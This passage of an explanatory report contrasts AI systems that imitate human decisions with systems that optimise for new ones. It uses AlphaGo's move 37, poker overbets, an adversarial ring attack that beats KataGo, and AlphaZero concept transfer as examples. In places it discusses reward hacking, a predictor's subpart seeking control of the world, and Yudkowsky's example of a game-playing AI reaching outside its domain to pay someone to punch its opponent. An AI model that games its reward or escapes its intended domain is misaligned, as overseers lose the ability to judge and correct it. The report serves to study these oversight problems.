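# AI decisions that humans have not considered, and how they differ from imitating human reasoning

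## Imitating human decisions and finding new ones

Developers can build an AI system to make decisions in two broad ways. They can train it on records of human decisions so that it chooses as people do. Or they can give it a measure of success and have it look for whatever scores best, including options that people have dismissed, never thought of or could not explain. A phone keyboard that guesses the next word mostly uses the first approach. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, mostly used the second.

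The difference matters most to the overseer, meaning the person, group or trusted system that judges an AI system's actions and can correct or stop it. An overseer can check a system that imitates people by asking what a competent person would have done. When a system is built to find better options than people do, a departure from human practice might be an improvement or a mistake, and the overseer cannot tell which from the departure alone.

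### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

Both kinds of system have a policy, which is a learned or written rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In one chess position, for example, a policy might give 60% to a knight move and 40% to a pawn move. A policy can be as simple as a look-up table or as elaborate as a procedure that searches before every action (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). People also have policies in this sense, so we can ask how much a machine's policy differs from a person's.

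Imitation learning trains a system to predict and reproduce what human demonstrators do. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers record situations and the actions people took in them, then train a model, such as a neural network, until its predicted actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The procedure doesn't measure whether those actions were good.

Imitating human decisions is difficult because small errors compound. A self-driving car that learns from recordings of careful drivers may drift slightly towards the kerb. The drivers never did this, so the recordings don't show how to steer back. The car's next action is then a worse guess, and it drifts further. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) write that one mistake during learning can lead to completely different events. Their imitator asks the demonstrator for help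 when it is unsure, and does so less often as it learns. Gammelli and colleagues describe another remedy, in which the learner acts, an expert records what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the learner trains further with these examples added. An imitator may therefore do something no human would do because it made an error, without having discovered anything.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to take actions that get a high score, called the reward, without telling it which action is right. One of the earliest algorithms, REINFORCE, adds up the reward over a whole task, then makes actions that led to high totals more likely and actions that led to low totals less likely. The system also has to explore, often by acting at random a small fraction of the time, because if it always does the same thing in a given situation, it learns nothing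 about the alternatives. Through exploration, RL can find actions that nobody demonstrated.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the two methods by what the human expert supplies. In reinforcement learning the expert scores the system's own behaviour, while in imitation learning the expert provides demonstrations. People can often score behaviour they could not produce themselves. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell who won a game between much stronger players.

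Search can find unfamiliar actions even without learning. A system with a model of how the world responds to its actions tries out plans in the model, compares the predicted results and carries out the first step of the best plan. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in roughly this way. The rules of chess supply an exact model, but a robot usually has to learn its model from data, and that model will contain mistakes.

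Copying and optimising can overlap. In inverse reinforcement learning, which textbooks classify as imitation, the system infers from demonstrations what reward the expert seems to be pursuing and then maximises that reward itself. It can therefore make decisions that no demonstrator made.

### Choices, and the steps behind them

"Replicating human reasoning" can mean making the choices people make or reaching choices by the steps people take, and a system can do either without the other. A pocket calculator gives the same product as a clerk with pencil and paper, but it uses binary circuits. A chess program could follow a teacher's method exactly (list the checks and captures, look at the replies, compare the resulting positions), carry it ten moves deeper than any teacher can, and choose a move no teacher would play.

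Imitation learning normally trains a model to match human choices, using records of situations and actions that leave out most of the thinking that led from one to the other. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises this as a possible limit on the method, because many demanding tasks may depend on intuition and planning that human actions reflect poorly.

The same gap appears in an argument about safety. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject the idea that an advanced imitator of humans would pose an extinction risk. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be an extremely poor imitation. Their argument is about the imitator's choices, but some objections are about the steps it takes to reach them. One objection, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer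 on AI risk, is that predicting people really well requires decisions about what to pay attention to. On this view, some part of the predictor must make those decisions in pursuit of a goal, and most goals are easier to reach with control over the world.

Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would only ever have seen its decisions affect the computation it belongs to. On the simplest account of its situation, it cannot affect the outside world, so it would have no reason to try. This answer depends on the part preferring simple accounts to complicated ones, which Cohen and Hutter treat as common knowledge and do not defend at length. If they are right, an imitator could work quite unlike a human and still make only human choices.

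### A worked example

Suppose people face the same decision many times and have three options. Let the value of an option be its chance of success.

| Option | Share of people who choose it | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.50 |
| B | 29.9% | 0.52 |
| C | 0.1% | 0.80 |

A perfect imitator picks each option as often as people do, so it gets the same average result, 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.299 × 0.52 + 0.001 × 0.80, or about 0.506. A maximiser that knows the true values always picks C and gets 0.80.

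*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* argues that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and that superhuman results from imitation typically come from doing what people do faster and more consistently. Here, consistency would mean always choosing B, the best of the common human choices, which yields 0.52. That is a gain of about 0.014, compared with about 0.294 for choosing C.

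*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a case between imitating human decisions and finding new ones. A model that predicts people, rather than merely copying them, could predict what someone more skilled than anyone in its data would do, if the question supposes that such a person exists. The model could then do better than the people in its data, but only as well as some conceivable human could.

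The two methods also differ in how they encounter C. A record of 1,000 human choices has about a 37% chance of containing no C. An RL system that picks at random among three options one time in ten tries C about once every thirty rounds, regardless of what people choose.

Suppose instead that C is truly worth 0.10, but the scoring still rates it at 0.80. The maximiser still takes C every time and now gets 0.10. The imitator takes C once in a thousand decisions and still averages about 0.506. The maximiser always picks the highest-scoring option, however few people choose it, so it gains when C's score is accurate and loses when the score is far too high.

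If C is worth either 0.80 or 0.10, the maximiser beats the imitator on average when the chance of 0.80 is above roughly 58%. That threshold would be low if C were chosen at random, but the maximiser chooses C because of its high score, which favours options whose scores are overestimates. Gammelli and colleagues warn that optimisation will naturally exploit a model's inaccuracies where predicted performance is high but actual performance may not be.

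Suppose 1,000 rare options are each worth 0.10 and one is worth 0.80. The scoring rates each poor option correctly 99% of the time and at 0.80 the other 1%, so about ten poor options tie with the good one. A maximiser choosing among the ties finds the good option roughly one time in eleven, far below 58%, even though the scoring is 99% accurate.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) warn in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that a reward that differs even rarely from what the designers want can lead to very bad results. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it.

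### Four kinds of unconsidered option

The 0.1% in the table does not show why people avoid C. They may have considered and rejected it, or never thought of it, and a record of choices looks the same either way. This report uses "unconsidered option" to mean a possible action that the relevant people have dismissed, have not thought of, or lack the knowledge to recognise as good. There are four kinds.

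1. Known but dismissed. A commuter gave up on the bus years ago because it was slow. The council has since opened a bus lane, and the bus now beats the car.
2. Not thought of, but seen to be good once shown. A family cannot get a sofa through a doorway until a neighbour suggests taking the door off its hinges.
3. Seen to be good only after someone teaches new facts or concepts. A man owes £5,000 on a car loan at 4% interest and £800 on a credit card at 25%, and puts every spare pound towards the loan because it is bigger. Advice to clear the small debt first looks backwards to him until he learns how interest works.
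4. Not understandable by any human. No example could be both genuine and clear to a reader, so the nearest everyday case has to come from another species. A dog benefits from a vaccination, and no amount of explanation will get the dog to see why. An option of this kind would be to every human what the injection is to the dog.

It is hard to show that an option is beyond all human understanding, because a person who cannot follow it does not know whether another month of teaching would enable them to.

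Saying that no human has considered a decision is a much stronger claim than saying that a particular overseer has not. A doctor in a small hospital may never have heard of a treatment that is routine at a specialist centre, but can call the centre and ask about it. If nobody has considered the treatment, the doctor needs a trial or some other evidence that does not depend on another person's experience. Imitation only helps with part of this problem, because a system that copies thousands of doctors will sometimes reproduce the specialist's choice for a doctor who cannot judge it.

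Showing that an option is new to everyone requires comparing it with what people have already done. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) tries to do this for machine-learning engineering tasks by scoring solutions on how far they depart from earlier human ones. Solutions by human gold-medallists averaged 0.744, and those by AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 1.423. Scores for agents running the smaller Qwen3-32B did not differ significantly from the gold-medallists' scores.

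The GPT-5 agents' solutions were more novel than the human ones but not more impactful. Among the people, by contrast, novelty rose with the medal, from 0.293 for bronze to 0.524 for silver and higher still for gold. The study also raises the possibility that an agent's apparently new solution may be one that people tried early on and abandoned.

### Cognitive uncontainability

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds and so cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the observer and the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, because the novice cannot imagine everything it might play, but containable in the wider world, where the novice knows it will not physically disturb the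 board.

A more intelligent machine can be contained in tic-tac-toe because the game is so small that people can play it perfectly. Even the best possible machine can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only if the machine can do nothing except mark squares on the grid. If it could somehow get a message out and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, it would be playing in a much larger domain than its opponent supposed.

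Uncontainability does not require superior ability. A system may search a part of the space of options that people handle badly, and so surprise them, while being less competent than they are overall. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. A toddler alone in a kitchen is a homelier example. Surprise is therefore poor evidence of skill, and an overseer who has just seen a baffling action has not yet learned whether something clever or something stupid produced it. (Yudkowsky keeps the word "strong" for agents whose winning strategies we would not recognise as successful in advance.)

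### Unpredictable moves and a predictable win

There is a short argument that an agent better than we are must be somewhat unpredictable to us. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they gave up the ability to predict its every move when they built a player better than themselves.

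Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than every person. Anyone who could do so could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than everyone.

The argument is sound for chess, but it rules out only precise and consistent prediction. Yampolskiy grants that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and a club player will correctly predict many of Deep Blue's moves, such as an obvious recapture. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, adds the qualification "without machine aid". This qualification is needed because anyone with a second copy of the program can predict the first by running it. Making the same decisions also doesn't necessarily make someone equally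 smart, since a person with a perfect list of moves would win the games without understanding them. The argument doesn't apply to a domain as simple as tic-tac-toe, because people already know the best play.

People can still predict that Deep Blue will win. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky, compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city. The passenger can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but can confidently predict that it will reach the airport, knowing that the friend wants to get there and is able to. If a road is closed, the friend will take another route to the airport. One reader replied that this isn't mysterious, since a thermostat set to 20°C works the same way. Nobody can predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but the temperature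 is easy to predict because the thermostat switches the heating on and off to keep the room at 20°C.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary chess opponent to show that the confidence comes from knowing how the moves are chosen. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random according to those probabilities. You have the same expectations about either player's next move, but different expectations about how the game will go. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it has probably seen something good that you missed, and your hopes of winning fall. Your hopes rise if RandomBlue plays the same move, because you conclude that the random draw produced a bad one.

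This also answers a sceptic who commented under *Belief in Intelligence* that a pinball reliably ends up in the hole at the bottom and nobody calls gravity a genius. Another commenter pointed out that you can work out where the ball will finish from the odds of each bounce. To work out that Kasparov will win, you have to know that he is trying to win and is good at it, because the odds you would give for each of his moves are not enough.

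Predicting the outcome therefore depends on knowing the system's target. This is unusually easy in chess, because the rules define a win and the program's target is what its programmers want. In the example where C is scored at 0.80, we can predict just as confidently that the maximiser will obtain a score of 0.80. But a high score is a good result only if the scoring reflects what the options are worth, and C is worth only 0.10.

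## Move 37: a Go move that experts had dismissed

The rules of Go define a win, so the scoring cannot misrepresent what the players want, unlike in the example with option C. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 board. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals, and won four. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators. DeepMind estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000.

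### How AlphaGo chose its moves

No computer can play Go by checking every continuation. According to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), a game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which gives a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. By comparison, the observable universe has an estimated 10^80 atoms. AlphaGo therefore had to pick out the few moves worth examining and judge a position without playing on to the end.

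*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built both. It covers the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The Seoul version was stronger but used the same design.

DeepMind began with behaviour cloning, which means training a model to imitate human choices. It trained a neural network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. For any position, the network gives a probability to every legal move. It correctly predicted the human move in 57.0% of positions that were not in its training data, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

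DeepMind then made a copy of the network and improved it through self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After each game, the REINFORCE algorithm changed the network's weights, written ρ, in proportion to

z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

for each move a that the network had played in a position s. Here p is the probability the network gave to the move, and z is the final result. A win therefore made even the bad moves in that game more likely, but over more than a million games, moves that tended to lead to wins came out ahead. The new network beat the purely imitative one more than 80% of the time. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead at all. Earlier networks that had learned only from human games had managed 11%.

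DeepMind trained a separate value network to predict the winner from a position. It was first trained on the human games, and it memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network could recognise the game without learning to judge the position. DeepMind then had the self-play network play 30 million new games against itself and took a single position from each. This brought the errors to 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. Nobody had data on perfect play, so the value network estimates the chance of winning when the self-play network plays both sides, as Dean points out.

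During a real game, AlphaGo combined these parts in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It ran a large number of simulated continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation it followed the move with the highest total of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through that move, and N is the number of those simulations. P is the probability that the network trained to predict human moves gives the move. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo judged it by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a very fast play-out to the end of the game. It then updated Q for every move on the path. When time ran out, it played the move it had simulated most often.

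DeepMind found that AlphaGo played better when the imitative network supplied P, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore used a model of human players to suggest moves and networks trained on game results to judge them.

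### How the search reached a 1-in-10,000 move

The famous figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from DeepMind. Google's blog post after the match gave it as the chance that a human would play move 37, "based on our data". *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), written during the match, reports that David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, found the number in the program's calculations when he returned to the control room after the game. Dean confirms that it is an output of the imitative network, which makes it a model's estimate for one position rather than a count of how often people played such a move.

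A probability of 1 in 10,000 is also less extraordinary than it sounds. At move 37 there are about 325 empty points on the board, and people seriously consider only a handful of them. If all but one of the empty points had a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, people would play one of these unlikely points about 3% of the time. The network gives tiny probabilities to both brilliant and pointless moves, so Silver could not tell from its estimate which kind move 37 was.

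The search could tell them apart because a low P delays a move without ruling it out. Suppose the conventional move in some position has a P of 0.3. Its bonus u shrinks each time the program simulates it, and after about 3,000 simulations it equals that of an untried move with a P of 0.0001, since 0.3 / 3,000 = 0.0001. If the conventional move's results are no better than what the program assumes about an untried move, the search will now try the rare one. After that, the results of the rare move's simulations matter most. If they stay good, Q stays high and the program returns to the move until it has simulated it more than any other.

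This took a great deal of computing. The 2016 paper describes a version that ran on many machines, with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. With a hundredth of the simulations, the same program might never have evaluated move 37, and its play would then have seemed more human.

One of AlphaGo's networks gave the move a low probability of being played by a human, but the program's simulations rated it highly as a way to win. The longer AlphaGo searches, the more weight its rule for choosing moves gives to the simulations. The 1-in-10,000 article says that AlphaGo "knew" no professional would play the move and played it anyway, which makes the choice sound like defiance.

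### The shoulder hit on the fifth line

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. Shoulder hits are normally played on the fourth line from the edge, against a stone on the third. The defender gets territory along the side, while the attacker gets a wall of stones facing the centre. AlphaGo played on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth. This offers the defender an extra line of territory, which players had long thought was too much to give away.

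*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, includes Silver's later account of the reaction. He says that players learn from a very young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line, and that some were so shocked they wondered whether Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher placing AlphaGo's stones, had put the stone in the wrong place. One commentator called the move very strange and another said, "I thought it was a mistake." Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. Fan Hui, who by then was advising DeepMind, said he had never seen a human play it and called it beautiful.

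The people who built AlphaGo also struggled to interpret its play. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that the colleague explaining the game was taken aback and paused. The people in the room then spent an hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan could be. Silver told a reporter that it was hard to know what to believe during the games because AlphaGo's evaluation differed from what the commentators were saying.

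AlphaGo won the game, and Silver attributes the win to the pattern that move 37 made in the middle of the board. The win is weak evidence for the move, because AlphaGo also won three games without it and might have beaten Lee with an ordinary move here too. Comparing many continuations of the move with many continuations of the alternatives gives better evidence. AlphaGo's search had done that, but it used a value network that might have misjudged an unusual position. The move persuaded people over time, as Go players studied it and tried the idea themselves. Silver says players now consider it reasonable and part of Go knowledge.

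Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, writes in a text published by the Barbican Centre, a London arts venue, that anyone can play an original move by placing stones at random, but a move is creative only if it is also effective. In a remark quoted on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, Lee said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. Calculating probabilities is still a fair description of what AlphaGo was doing.

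Move 37 belongs mainly to the first kind of unconsidered option, those that are known but dismissed. Players knew what a fifth-line shoulder hit was, but they had a rule against it. The rule was a sensible summary of many games, and it saved them from thinking about the move each time. It also left them little chance of finding the positions where the rule was wrong.

People can break such rules too. In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which DeepMind also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo then made a string of poor moves and lost.

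### AlphaGo Zero and the corner patterns

AlphaGo had learned from human games before it departed from them. Its successor AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from the rules alone and learned only by playing itself. (DeepMind then applied the same approach to chess with AlphaZero, whose ideas researchers later tried to teach to grandmasters.)

Go players memorise joseki, standard sequences of moves for the corners of the board, refined over many centuries. Silver says that over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero came to play human joseki without having seen any. As training continued, it dropped some of these in favour of sequences that people did not know. Professionals have since studied the new sequences and play them in top competitions.

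AlphaGo Zero arrived at the human joseki before it found something that beat them, so it had not simply missed them. That it played them at all suggests they are good moves for a player of a certain strength. We can't tell from Silver's account whether every replacement was an improvement, since a self-taught program can also drift into habits that only work against itself. This is less likely for the new joseki that human professionals adopted in games against one another.

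These sequences fit the second kind of option better than the first, because nobody had rejected them. Once players saw them, they could verify them by working through the variations.

### Overbets in poker

Poker players had also dismissed a strategy, and the cause is clearer than in Go. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Brown recalls that human players sized their bets in proportion to the pot. With $100 in the pot, they might bet $25 to $100, or $150 if they felt adventurous, while Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000.

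Strong players had ignored these "overbets" because they associated them with bad players, who pushed all their chips in for no reason and usually lost them. Brown says overbets work very well in the right spots and with the right balance of hands.

If the pot holds P and you bet B, your opponent must risk B to win P + B, so calling breaks even when a fraction B / (P + 2B) of your bets are bluffs. With $100 in the pot, that fraction is one in three for a $100 bet and just under one in two for a $10,000 bet. If you make the larger bet and bluff at that rate, an opponent with the second-best possible hand, which beats all the bluffs but loses to the best hand, faces almost a coin toss for a huge sum. Brown describes experts taking five minutes over such decisions. A bad player who overbets with the wrong mixture of hands gives the opponent an easy decision.

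The experts were right that most of the overbets they had seen were bad, but they wrongly judged the move by the people who usually made it. An overseer who reasoned the same way would reject any option that resembled a beginner's error. Most of those rejections would be right, but some would rule out a good option.

A single hand of poker depends so much on luck that it is almost no evidence of skill, so players had to judge Libratus by its winnings over a long match. Each evening, the researchers gave them a record of every hand Libratus had held that day, including those it would normally have kept hidden. The players lost despite this unusual advantage. Overbets, which are bets larger than the pot, have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

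People sometimes avoid an option because their goal differs slightly from what the machine maximises. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk to each other. When it played Germany, it built fleets early and left its border with France weakly defended, which experienced players regard as reckless. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that he and others could probably improve their average results by copying it. He still doesn't play the full opening, because he hates throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Whether Diplodocus's choice is better for him depends on how much he minds an occasional disaster, which the program's results don't measure.

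### What people learned from Go programs

Since 2017, anyone with a decent computer has been able to study with a superhuman Go program. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) asked whether professionals play better as a result. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. Using a Go program and 58 billion simulated game patterns, they compared the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. A smaller gap meant a better decision.

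They found that human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Novel moves, meaning ones that did not appear in the earlier records, became more common and became associated with better decisions. They attribute this to the programs prompting people to break away from traditional strategies and explore.

TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who trains with AI, disagrees in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, arguing that the study's own data point to a minimal effect on human performance.

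The method leaves room for this dispute because professionals learn from Go programs, and the study also uses one to rate their moves. A professional who memorises an opening the program rates highly will score higher on those moves, even if their judgement in unfamiliar positions has not improved. Still, remembering good openings helps win games, and people have always learned Go partly by memorising. The study is good evidence that professionals now make moves a strong program rates more highly, but weaker evidence that they understand why those moves are good.

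Professionals have changed how they work. Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, spends more than ten hours a day with AI, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. His moves match the program's suggestion 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5%, so even he usually chooses a different move.

### Simple strategies that beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program and one of the strongest in the world. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not good at Go.

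Its main trick is to let KataGo form a ring around a small group of stones, then slowly surround that ring from outside. KataGo responds too late to save the ring and loses a huge number of stones at once. People can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program playing online.

The ring is a real example of KataGo giving a bad option a high score. KataGo's evaluation is excellent in the sort of positions that arise when strong players try to win, but its training had included very few large rings under attack. The attacker searched for positions that KataGo misjudged, then steered the game into them.

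Researchers have had limited success in fixing this. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, the second alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

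### The 2026 match against Shin Jinseo

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo beat KataGo 2–1 in an official three-game match in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, starting with two black stones already on the board, which is worth about 17 points. He also had five hours to think, while the organisers limited KataGo to 20 seconds a move and stopped it from calculating during his turns. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* made the result sound like a reversal of 2016, despite these advantages.

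He had won with three stones in training, but never with two. An early move by KataGo surprised him in the first game, and he said afterwards that all his preparation had been useless and that he had felt like asking to start again. He made a small error at move 90, which KataGo exploited immediately.

He won the second game by 4.5 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that he chose a long, well-studied corner sequence that used up much of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. In the third game he avoided fights, built up solid territory and won by 11.5 points. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, puts his chance of winning at the start of that game at 99%. Such estimates normally assume that both sides play like the program. Before the match, people in the Go world thought that winning even one game would be a good result for him.

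Shin Jinseo beat KataGo by keeping the game in positions with fewer surprising moves, rather than by understanding those moves. He also needed a head start to win.

According to the Guangzhou newspaper's report on the second game, when an AI leaves a weak group of stones undefended, its human opponent is almost certain that it has an answer ready, and so plays more timidly. This caution is usually wise. But in the ring attack, KataGo leaves a weak group undefended and has no answer. The two situations can look the same to the opponent, so a professional who always trusted the program would miss the chance to win.

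### Why a Go move can be judged

In Go, people can find out whether a surprising move works without understanding it, because every game ends in an exact score. A computer can also simulate the game perfectly, so researchers can play out the same position thousands of times with the move and thousands of times without it. The ring attack shows that they should use varied opponents, because KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself without fixing the flaw.

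Losing at Go is also harmless, as it was in the 30 million games that AlphaGo played to train its value network. If move 37 had been a blunder, DeepMind would have lost one game of a five-game match and some prestige.

Suppose Silver had been required to approve each move in Seoul, and could approve only those whose purpose he understood. Like the commentators, he didn't know what move 37 was for, so he would have had to refuse it, even though in Go he could safely have allowed it and waited for the result. The MONA paper, which describes a training method meant to keep an AI system's plans within what its overseer can foresee, uses move 37 to discuss what such caution might sacrifice.

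## Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters

If an overseer can't see the point of a good move, someone could try to teach it to them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this in chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, for ideas missing from human games, then tried to teach some of these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, by showing example positions.

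AlphaZero has a single neural network that gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. A search like AlphaGo's uses both outputs to choose a move.

### Knowledge that only the machine has

Schut and colleagues picture human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M. The overlap contains knowledge common to both, such as that a queen is worth more than a pawn. Researchers who study neural networks mostly study this overlap, because they start with a human idea and check whether the network has it. Schut and colleagues looked for knowledge in M but outside H. They give move 37 as a prominent example, although Go players knew of that move and had dismissed it.

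Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge". It is knowledge because someone can use it to do a task. For example, a person who has learned what a beak is can point out beaks on birds they have never seen. It is a unit because it leaves out everything irrelevant. To make this definition testable, they require that a concept can be taught to another person or program and help them solve new problems. This excludes any idea that helps AlphaZero but that no person or other program could learn, so the study can't show whether such ideas exist.

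### Finding a concept in the network

Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a list of numbers. In layer 19, one of two layers where the researchers looked for new concepts, the list has 16,384 entries. The researchers represent a concept as a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the position shows the concept. The method would miss any concept that doesn't take this form.

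They didn't know which concepts they were looking for, so they started from AlphaZero's preferences. In any position, the search produces one line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates lower. If an idea lies behind the preference, the idea should usually be more present along the preferred line. The researchers therefore looked for weights v that satisfy

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of the worse one. Among all the weights that satisfy this, they chose those whose sizes add up to the smallest total. This makes most of the weights zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the numbers.

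Suppose the lists had three numbers, (5, 2, 7) in the preferred line and (1, 2, 8) in the worse one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 5 and 1, so the first number is enough to tell the lines apart. Weights of zero everywhere would also satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version needs some minimum gap between the scores. Finding the weights is a convex optimisation problem, which means that if no small change improves a solution, no large change will either, and computers can solve such problems reliably.

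For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branch off from it after a move or two. Because any two lines differ in many ways, some weights could fit the first pair by accident, and the extra comparisons rule these out.

To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, the researchers took positions where two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker on average.

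### Two filters

This procedure produces many directions that are familiar or that apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues first removed the directions they couldn't teach to another program. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples to match the finished program's move probabilities, then tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the directions.

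After 50 passes through a small set of examples, students could reach a level on the concept that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

The other filter removed ideas that human games already contain. The researchers ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and worked out a set of basic directions for each group. They then tried to rebuild each concept by adding up directions from one set or the other, and kept it only if AlphaZero's set gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

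There is some evidence that AlphaZero's games contain more to find than human games do. In layer 19, positions from its games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games, although the boards were no more varied. But the games people have played show only part of what they know. A grandmaster may know an idea well but rarely get to use it because opponents avoid the positions where it works, and the filter could then count that idea as new.

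### The lessons and the scores

Each grandmaster studied a different set of three or four concepts, for 13 concepts in all. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
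|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. Both versions report 36 to 48 puzzles per player. This is three times 12 to 16, so it appears to include the puzzles in the lesson, which the player had already seen.

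### A bishop move that seems to waste time

In one puzzle, the grandmaster had to choose White's ninth move and put the bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5 instead. Black then attacks the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. White seems to have gained nothing and given Black a free pawn move.

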